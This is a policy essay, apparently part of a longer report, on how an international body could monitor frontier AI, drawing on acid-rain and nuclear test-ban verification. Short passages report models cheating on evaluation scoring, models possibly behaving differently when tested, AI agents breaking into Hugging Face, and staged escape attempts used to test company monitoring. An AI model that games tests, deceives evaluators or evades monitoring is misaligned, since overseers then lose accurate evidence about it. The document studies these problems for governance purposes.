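EMEP's main parts are its own data, treaty funding and the main emitters as members. None of the three AI bodies has treaty funding, and only the Network has its own data, though not much. The Safety Report has none of these parts, since only one of the two countries that build most of the models nominated an adviser to it.

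The lack of treaty funding is the least serious of these gaps, since EMEP operated without it until 1988. Membership is harder to fix, because the experts from the United States and China who contribute to the UN Panel and the Safety Report cannot promise their governments' money or data. Even a government that joined could not simply hand over what its country's AI developers know, because private companies now build nine out of ten notable AI models, whereas many European states in the 1980s owned the power stations that emitted the sulphur.

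The lack of repeated measurements may be the easiest gap to close, because the Network already has the institutes and the beginnings of a method. It could run the same tests on each new frontier model, and the UN Panel could review the results for everyone outside the Network. But China would then be asked to trust figures it had no part in producing, much as other governments were in 1972 with Sweden's estimate of the sulphur reaching it from abroad.

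## What would an AI monitoring body measure, and how well?

EMEP's founders had little trouble choosing what to measure, because sulphur did much of the damage and any competent laboratory could measure it. No one can directly measure how dangerous an AI model is, so a monitoring body would have to track proxies, and six seem plausible.

| Quantity | Unit | Source of the figures | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
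| Computing power used in training | Arithmetic operations | Developers' records or outside estimates | Better methods get more ability from the same computing power |
| Dangerous capabilities in biology and cyberattack | Extra success for people who use the model, or hacking tasks solved | Trials with volunteers, practice networks | The practice task may be easier or harder than a real attack |
| Length of task completed | Hours a skilled person would need | Timed human attempts and repeated model runs | Few long tasks, and few people timed on them |
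| Tendencies such as deception | Share of test situations in which the model misbehaves | Staged situations | Tests can miss rare behaviour |
| AI research done by AI | Per cent of the work | Companies' internal records | No agreed definition, and companies control the evidence |
| Incidents | Number per year | Disclosures by companies and victims | Under-reporting |

### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out while training a model. It appeals to regulators because chips and power stations are hard to hide. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

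Compute is a weak guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A body that tested only models above that level would have missed them. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute these models used, so the body would also have needed Anthropic's records.

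European governments had an easier version of this problem when they estimated sulphur emissions from coal use, because the sulphur emitted per tonne of a given coal at a given power station changed little from year to year. The equivalent factor for AI, ability per operation, changes whenever researchers find a better method, and companies keep their methods secret. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only about 10²⁵ in two years. Compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, could still help a monitoring body decide which companies to watch.

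In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure closer to ability. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He published OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

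Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures but objected that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists three Claude models with nearly the same loss that scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan added that a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks might be more dangerous. He also noted that each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

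### Biology and cyberattack

Evaluators can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon by running a trial like those for new drugs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a design in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. The difference in success rates shows how much the model helped.

Such trials need a lot of people. If 12 of 60 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 60 succeed without it, the model seems to double the success rate from 10% to 20%. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 4 to 16 points. But recruiting 600 volunteers for every new frontier model would be expensive, and the next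 model might come out before the trial finished.

Hacking tests are cheaper because a computer can check whether the model broke in, and evaluators can repeat the test as often as they like. But the tests are less realistic if nobody is defending the practice network.

Both kinds of test give a lower bound on ability. A model that fails to break into the network may still be able to do so, because the evaluators may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Finding the set-up that gets the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. It matters so much that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* forecasts the performance of low- and high-elicitation agents separately on hacking, software and research tasks. EMEP's laboratories could err in either direction, usually by a few per cent, whereas an AI evaluator is more likely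 to underestimate and can't easily tell by how much.

Cheating is the main exception, because a model that finds a loophole in the scoring can seem more capable than it is. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself is usually several times faster.

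METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its researchers estimate the time a task takes a human professional. They pay professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then take the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Some tasks have no reliable time, so METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

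The model then attempts every task six times. Staff look for cheating, correct the scores and fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *H* is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k · log₂(H/t)))

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and P is one half. For example, a model with a horizon of two hours and a *k* of 0.6 would succeed on about 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes.

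Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's results from November. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. They were about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours for public models, on a new set of harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's professionals were systematically faster or slower than typical ones, by as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave its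 harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Even with perfect timings, doubling the time horizon would not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability lacks the equal steps of the Celsius scale.

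The 30% Club could ask governments to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, but negotiators could not ask for a 30% cut in AI capability because nobody could define it. They could still agree on what to do when a model passes a particular test, because they would only need to know whether it had passed.

The range of tasks is another limitation. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to fields such as self-driving, using less robust data, and found similar growth but very different horizons. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. That gap is too large to ignore, although the comparison is rough because the companies'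 tasks were different from METR's.

METR has begun to test work that needs judgement. In one exercise it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They rated the newest models as borderline, however, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. Such scoring takes skilled people's time and depends on their opinions, so two institutes would find it harder to reproduce each other's results.

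### Tests wear out

A test is no longer useful for comparing models when most of them get nearly everything right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened with MMLU, a widely used exam of academic knowledge. Scores rose from 43.9% to 90.2%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, leaving little room to improve.

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the most capable models well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model failed so few tasks that METR could hardly tell where its limit was. That January, METR had doubled its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31, and it had timed people on just five of them. It later warned that this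 set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is why it needed harder tasks for its November update.

New tasks can change the result, though. In January, METR (2026) replaced a set of 170 tasks with one of 228, most of them carried over from the old set. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. These changes came from the tasks rather than the models, probably because the new set had a slightly different mix of difficulty. EMEP's laboratories also replaced their equipment, but they were still measuring the same thing, sulphur, afterwards.

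The usual remedy is to run both the old and new tests on the same models. METR could do this for only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier set, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A monitoring body would therefore want developers to keep old frontier models available for testing.

Stricter scoring can also keep a test useful for longer. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly on any one try, which leaves little room for improvement under the usual scoring. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly five times out of five, and the tries are independent, the model will score about 77%, which leaves a good deal more room.

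The right score depends on the risk. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs only one success, so the best attempt matters for hacking and biology. For a model that controls something important, such as a power grid, the consistent score matters more. The two can be far apart. In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of about two hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

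Tests may become unreliable faster once governments attach consequences to the scores. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, 2026) applies Goodhart's law, the observation that people judged by a number tend to improve the number instead of what it is meant to track. Tall chimneys, for example, improved nearby air pollution readings without reducing emissions. A monitoring body could keep some of its test questions secret and replace them often, but this would make its figures harder to compare from year to year.

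### Deception, AI research and incidents

To measure a tendency such as deception, evaluators put a model in situations where it could gain by misleading someone and count how often it does. The main statistical difficulty is detecting rare behaviour. If a model deceives its user once in every 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations have a 90% chance of containing no case, but a service with a million conversations a day would have about 100 cases daily. Models may also behave differently when tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this could undermine the value of the evidence.

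The share of AI research done by AI is a newer measure. Anthropic proposed it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But the company used its own models to rate the work, and "led" is open to interpretation, so another company could report half or twice the share for the same work.

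The share also would not show how fast research is going. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, according to AP (2026), that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Claude had only added its 26% to what people were already doing, output would have grown by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The rest of the increase might have come from AI helping with work that people led, or from more staff and compute. A monitoring body would probably need to measure both AI's share of the work and the speed of research.

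Incidents are the closest thing to direct evidence of harm, but they are also the hardest to count. Outsiders learned how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely because the two companies disclosed it. If the number of recorded incidents doubled, the cause could be more dangerous AI systems, heavier use, or more honest reporting by companies. A company could also easily have the worst record because it looked hardest for failures.

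It would help to agree on definitions and to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Even a poor count might sway governments, as the forest surveys did in West Germany.

### When two institutes disagree

EMEP's laboratories checked each other by analysing portions of the same sample. An AI equivalent would start with two institutes testing the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks. If one reported 40% success and the other 60%, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because the gap is nearly three times its standard error. With only 20 tasks, the same gap would be 1.3 times its standard error, and the institutes should run more tests before looking for a cause.

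*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that prompts, model settings and the surrounding software are part of what a test measures, and that a failure may mean only that the test is broken. A shared protocol could distinguish between the likely causes of a failure.

| Possible cause of the gap | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Different versions of the model | Record the exact version, and rerun both tests on the same day |
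| Different prompts | Exchange prompts and keep everything else the same |
| Different tools or agent software | Run the model in one institute's software at both sites |
| Different limits on time or text | Set the same limit, then double it at both sites |
| Different numbers of attempts | Report the first attempt separately from the best of several |
| Different marking | Have each institute mark the other's saved transcripts |
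| Different treatment of crashes and cheating | Agree which runs to discard before seeing the scores |
| Different safety filters | Count refusals separately from failures |

The number of attempts alone could produce a large gap. A model with a 40% chance of solving each task on one attempt has a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three, if the attempts are independent.

It makes sense to compare the two institutes' marking first, because that needs no new runs. If they mark the transcripts alike, each then runs the other's entire set-up. If the first institute now gets 60%, the settings explain the gap, and the two can swap them one at a time to find which ones matter. If it still gets 40%, one of the institutes has probably left something out of the description of its set-up, or the developer has updated the model between runs.

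The separate effects of these causes may not add up to their combined effect. More time alone might raise the first institute's score from 40% to 45%, and better tools alone to 47%, but both together to 60%, because the tools are most useful to a model that has time to use them. The institutes would have to test combinations as well as single changes.

Even then, they would not know which score was right, because nobody can prepare a model with a known ability the way EMEP's chemical centre prepared synthetic samples with a known amount of sulphate. The 60% score is better if the aim is to find the most a model can do, but 40% might be better if the aim is to predict what an ordinary user would achieve. The protocol would therefore have to state the aim in advance.

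METR has done something like this within one organisation. When it moved from its own testing software to a system built by Britain's AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in the old software to 164 in the new, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Two of the models did significantly better in the old software. But most of the differences were small compared with the overall uncertainty, and three models that METR also tested on the larger set of tasks got nearly the same results in both systems. This agreement is encouraging, though the same staff ran both sets of tests. Results in the Network's first joint exercise, which involved several institutes, were more sensitive to small differences in method.

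### Permission to test

Anyone can test a released model without asking the developer, much as Norway could measure British sulphur in its own rain without asking Britain. The US government's NTIA, in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), notes that some evaluations need no help from the developer. But an unreleased model stays on the company's computers, where outsiders can test it only if the company agrees or the law compels it. This is a problem for the measurement-first sequence. Because that sequence postpones binding international rules, the body would depend on voluntary access to the newest models unless its members passed national laws requiring companies to provide it.

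Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough. According to Apollo, tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger then depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures.

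Evaluators who rely on companies' permission have a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to and free use of their models for its research. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies promised to embed outside evaluators, with access much like an employee's. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out terms for this in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. They say each company should admit several organisations with different expertise,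 give them the same access as its senior risk staff, and protect them from retaliation, including loss of funding. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, and the company should be able to remove material only temporarily and on limited grounds, such as security or intellectual property.

Companies have not fully met these terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the agreements well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for METR's assessment of research speed, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered.

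Anthropic said it did this so that the information would not help other AI developers. That would arguably count as protecting intellectual property, so an evaluator could work under the letter's conditions and still publish conclusions that no foreign government could check. The Moscow modelling centre also published results from secret data, but neighbouring countries could check these against measurements from their own stations downwind.

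Even full access does not guarantee useful results, because evaluators can see a great deal and still not test the point at issue. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses this problem. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what the developer claims, what the evaluators tested, and what evidence connects the two.

For example, a company might claim that its staff would notice an AI agent trying to escape its test environment. An evaluator could test this by staging a hundred attempts and counting how many the monitoring catches. The evaluator would learn little from reading every log and finding no attempts, because the monitoring might have missed them. METR has run exercises against the internal monitoring systems of OpenAI and Anthropic.

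Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify before publishing the results. Apollo warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if companies can ignore their findings. An international body could use the published results to compare companies, provided it got them all to make the same claims.

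## Can rivals share measurements of a technology with military uses?

American and Chinese institutions produce nearly nine out of ten notable AI models, so an international monitoring body would need data from two military rivals. The closest precedent is the detection of nuclear tests, which American and Soviet scientists began working on together in 1958. A shared detection network now covers most of the world, although the treaty it serves has not taken effect.

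### Agreement in 1958, deadlock in 1959

From 1946, the United States wanted a working control system before any political agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first, as Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. By 1957 both saw a ban on nuclear tests as a manageable first step, but they still disagreed about whether measurement or rules should come first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected technical talks as an attempt to delay the end of testing. President Eisenhower insisted on them, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and Khrushchev agreed to the talks in May 1958.

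Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva that July and August. They agreed that instruments could easily detect explosions in the air or the sea. Underground tests were harder to detect because a small explosion and an earthquake produce similar seismic waves, and the experts had data from only one underground test, an American one of 1.7 kilotons. They still concluded that a network of 160 to 170 land stations could police a ban. They expected that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion and that inspectors would have to visit those sites, according to a passage of their report quoted in *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) attributes the lower figure to the Soviet Union and the higher one to the United States, so the agreed range already reflected a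 disagreement between the two countries.

Starting with measurement seemed to work. Eisenhower immediately offered to negotiate a test ban on the basis of the experts' report, and talks began ten weeks later. But in October 1958 the United States finished a new series of tests, and five of the underground ones produced useful seismic signals. American seismologists concluded from these signals that small underground tests were considerably harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When experts from both countries met to discuss it in late 1959, they argued about the quality of the instruments, which stations' readings to discard and which magnitude scale to use.

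Two formulas sum up the most important disagreement. Each relates an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude *M*, using base-10 logarithms.

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet formulas for an explosion's seismic magnitude agree at about 45 kilotons but diverge for smaller explosions. A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so monitors would have to tell a one-kiloton test apart from 25,000 earthquakes a year by the American estimate, but only 3,000 by the final Soviet estimate.

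Every scientist took their own government's side. Barth finds no evidence that either delegation was insincere, and the physicist Hans Bethe's case suggests that the Americans were not simply following their politics. Bethe supported a ban but defended the theory most damaging to it, that a bomb in a large underground cavity might produce a signal 300 times weaker. The data allowed several honest readings, and each side settled on the one that suited its government. This counts against the premise that shared data narrows disagreement. The modellers in Oslo and Moscow did better with sulphur, but they had more data and much less was at stake.

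The diplomats also disagreed about who should staff the stations. According to *Deadlock at Geneva*, a 1959 newspaper report, Soviet delegates asked how they could know that international staff would not cover up for the United States and Britain. The Americans and British replied that only international staff could make the system trustworthy.

In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. These were mostly the tests the experts had found easy to detect, so the measurements probably influenced what the treaty covered. But Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with moving both sides to make a serious effort, which supports the view that a crisis has to come first.

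### Practising on earthquakes

According to Richards and Zavales's *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the most important technical issues in monitoring a full nuclear test ban had all become apparent by 1963. Governments took another 33 years to agree on a ban. In 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left an expert meeting convinced that occasional meetings would lead nowhere. Sweden later proposed a group of experts to make at least some progress while the superpowers argued about whether anyone could verify a ban (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2019).

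The Group of Scientific Experts met under the Geneva disarmament conference from 1976 to 1996. American and Soviet scientists took part within its first year or so, and a Chinese seismologist had joined them by 1986. Its task was to design a network of seismic stations, the links to carry their data and the centres to process it. It left the question of a nuclear test ban to diplomats.

Console, a member of the group, explains that it divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements for every signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II was the full recording, which a station sent only on request, for events of particular interest.

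The group tried out its designs in three large tests. In 1984 the participating countries exchanged mainly Level I data, mostly over the telegraph links that weather services used. In 1991 they added full recordings. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. The third test ran from January 1995 to February 2000 with a single prototype centre in Arlington. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events.

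Nearly all of these events were natural earthquakes, so rival states could practise exchanging data without exposing anything about their weapons. This probably helped the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts keep working through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Its members unanimously adopted the group's *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* in 1984. When governments negotiated a full ban in the 1990s, they could write a partly tested network into the treaty. The end of the Cold War explains the timing of the talks better than the group's work does, but without that work the negotiators would have had to design the monitoring from scratch.

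### A network without a treaty in force

The Geneva talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ended without consensus in August 1996, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). The treaty takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023.

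The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives the opponents' main arguments, which were that the treaty would hinder modernisation of American weapons and that adversaries would cheat undetected. Forty years of seismology had greatly improved detection, but people who disliked the ban for other reasons could still call detection inadequate.

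The signatories built the network anyway. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, including stations in the United States and one in China that the organisation certified in 2025. No country except North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century. The network may be part of the reason, but the United States stopped testing in 1992, before the treaty existed.

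A dispute in 2026 exposed the limits of monitoring without a treaty in force. On 6 February an American official accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day (JIIA, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). Eleven days later he added that they had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that, so the organisation could not determine their cause (CTBTO, 2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian institute, examined its own recording and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

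The United States claimed that China had muffled the explosion in a cavity, the technique Bethe described in 1959. Liang cites a 2012 American scientific review that found a cavity in rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne test would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes.

On-site inspectors might settle the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only after it takes effect. A state can also interfere with the stations it hosts. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that in 2020 the US State Department complained that China had blocked access to its seismic sensors. Still, the shared data narrowed the dispute a good deal. If China tested a weapon that day, the explosion was either very small or well muffled.

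### Atomic energy and biological weapons

The IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty that its inspectors now help to verify. This precedent gives only limited support to setting up an institution first and agreeing limits later. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) says the IAEA's founders wanted it to promote peaceful nuclear energy as well as limit military use, so it had something to offer from the start. The treaty also needed a political motive that the agency could not supply. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports an argument by Boudreaux and others that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

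By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention imposed a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a verification proposal because it worried about proprietary information. This may be a closer precedent for AI than sulphur is, because much of the knowledge belongs to companies and also has harmless uses. The precedent is discouraging whether a regime starts with a ban or with measurement, because the ban alone failed to reveal a large violation and concern for commercial secrets then helped to keep measurement out.

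Rivals have accepted far more intrusive monitoring after agreeing on limits. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a class of missiles. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty American inspectors then lived next to a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, checking the trucks that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Neither government would likely have admitted inspectors merely to collect data.

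Even then, a government can end the arrangement when relations worsen. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. It said it would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but the United States could no longer check this on site.

### Why AI is harder

A seismogram shows that a bomb went off but not how to build one. Some AI test results reveal much more than that. If a model breaks into a practice network, the record contains a working method of attack. In biology, even the test questions can be dangerous because they show which steps experts consider difficult. Such material is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm.

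Scores alone can be sensitive too. Suppose an American model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and a Chinese model solves 30%. Sharing the scores would show both governments roughly how large the American lead was, and either might respond by speeding up. Governments might also want to distort their scores, upward to deter an attack or downward to avoid limits. With sulphur, they mainly had a reason to understate their emissions.

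Testing also creates opportunities for theft. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A developer can also train its own model to imitate another's answers, which is called distillation, though a few thousand test answers are probably too few to help much. But a testing body with long, unrestricted access to unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies, and its staff could learn a good deal about a developer's techniques without copying anything.

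Governments may also have more reason to resist limits on AI than on sulphur dioxide. Sulphur dioxide was waste, and cutting emissions cost governments only money, but a powerful AI model is an asset to the state that has it. Skill at finding flaws in software helps defend networks as well as attack them, so a government might refuse to limit its own skill even if it wanted to keep that skill from others. Dual use also complicates inspection, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same computer chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present, whereas AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous and revise their methods every 6 to 24 months.

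### Who is harmed by whose AI?

EMEP's source–receptor matrix showed governments how much pollution reached them from abroad, which gave many of them a reason to keep measuring. With AI, a government's reason to measure depends on the type of harm. If a developer loses control of a model, its own country is likely to be among the victims. If criminals misuse the model, the victims could be anywhere. If an army uses it against a rival, the harm is intended, and the government responsible does not want to document it.

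An AI version of the matrix could have a row for each country whose companies build models and a column for each country that suffers harm. In a made-up example, country B records 100 serious cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI. Investigators identify the model in 40 cases, and in 25 of them it came from country A. Models from A could therefore account for anywhere from 25% to 85% of the attacks, depending on the 60 untraced cases. EMEP had a similar gap because the Soviet Union kept its emission map secret, but scientists could at least calculate where the wind would carry the sulphur.

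A complete count would still be less useful than EMEP's table. If A halved its sulphur emissions, it would send B about half as much sulphur. But if A's companies withdrew a model, attackers could switch to another country's model or to one whose weights anyone can download. If 80% of the attackers switched, B would avoid only 5 of the 25 attacks. Governments would also have to decide whether an attack counts against the country of the developer, the attacker or the computers involved. Each government would presumably favour the rule that made it look best.

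A simpler table might be enough to start with. Each government could report AI-related harm on its own territory, using common definitions and without saying who built the model. West Germany changed its position because of damage to its own forests, without much regard to whose sulphur had caused it. Rivals could share such a table fairly safely, though they might still hide attacks on military networks.

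### What Washington and Beijing do now

The United States let the General Assembly create the UN Panel without a vote in August 2025. It was willing to object at that meeting, where it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States voted against them. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations record. An American diplomat objected that the Panel went far beyond what the UN was entitled and qualified to do, Broadband Breakfast reported in *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

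China is not a member of the Network and has proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from a Chinese-led programme with a co-leader from Cambridge, recommends a system centred on the UN. It also criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as signs of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. The United States and China both seem to prefer forums where they have more influence. The United States helped to found a small club without China, while China supports the UN, where it can count on many developing countries. Neither government has rejected joint measurement in principle, but they have no shared forum for it.

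In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The two governments can evidently discuss a technical dispute about AI, but the talks did not settle this one. The dispute also makes joint testing harder, because testing a model and distilling it both involve sending it large numbers of questions. If a Chinese institute asked for broad access to an American company's model, the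 company could easily suspect that the institute wanted to copy it.

American testing policy is another obstacle. A presidential order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). A government that treats models as sensitive exports is unlikely to let Chinese officials test them before release. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Without that information, other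 governments cannot adopt the American method or compare their own results with it.

### Ways to share less

Rivals could still share something if they shared less. There are at least five ways to do it.

| Arrangement | What it hides | What trust it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only aggregate scores | Tasks, prompts and transcripts | That the testers ran the whole test and reported the result honestly |
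| Tiered access | Hazardous details, from everyone outside a small group | That the group does not leak or misreport what it sees |
| Each state tests its own models by a common method | The models and how they work | That each state tries hard to find the most its models can do, and tests them all |
| Share work on safety measures only | What each side's models can do | That the shared tools contain no deliberate flaws, and that neither side uses the work to spy |
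| Watch remote signs, such as power use | Nearly everything about the models | Little, where outsiders can observe the signs themselves |

States would find it easiest to agree on sharing aggregate scores, but these would give a sceptical government little to check. If China reported that a model had solved 40% of the tasks, American experts could not check the marking or see whether the testers had given up too early. States could reveal even less by reporting only whether a model had passed an agreed threshold. This would hide the size of any lead, but rivals would still learn something important each time a model passed.

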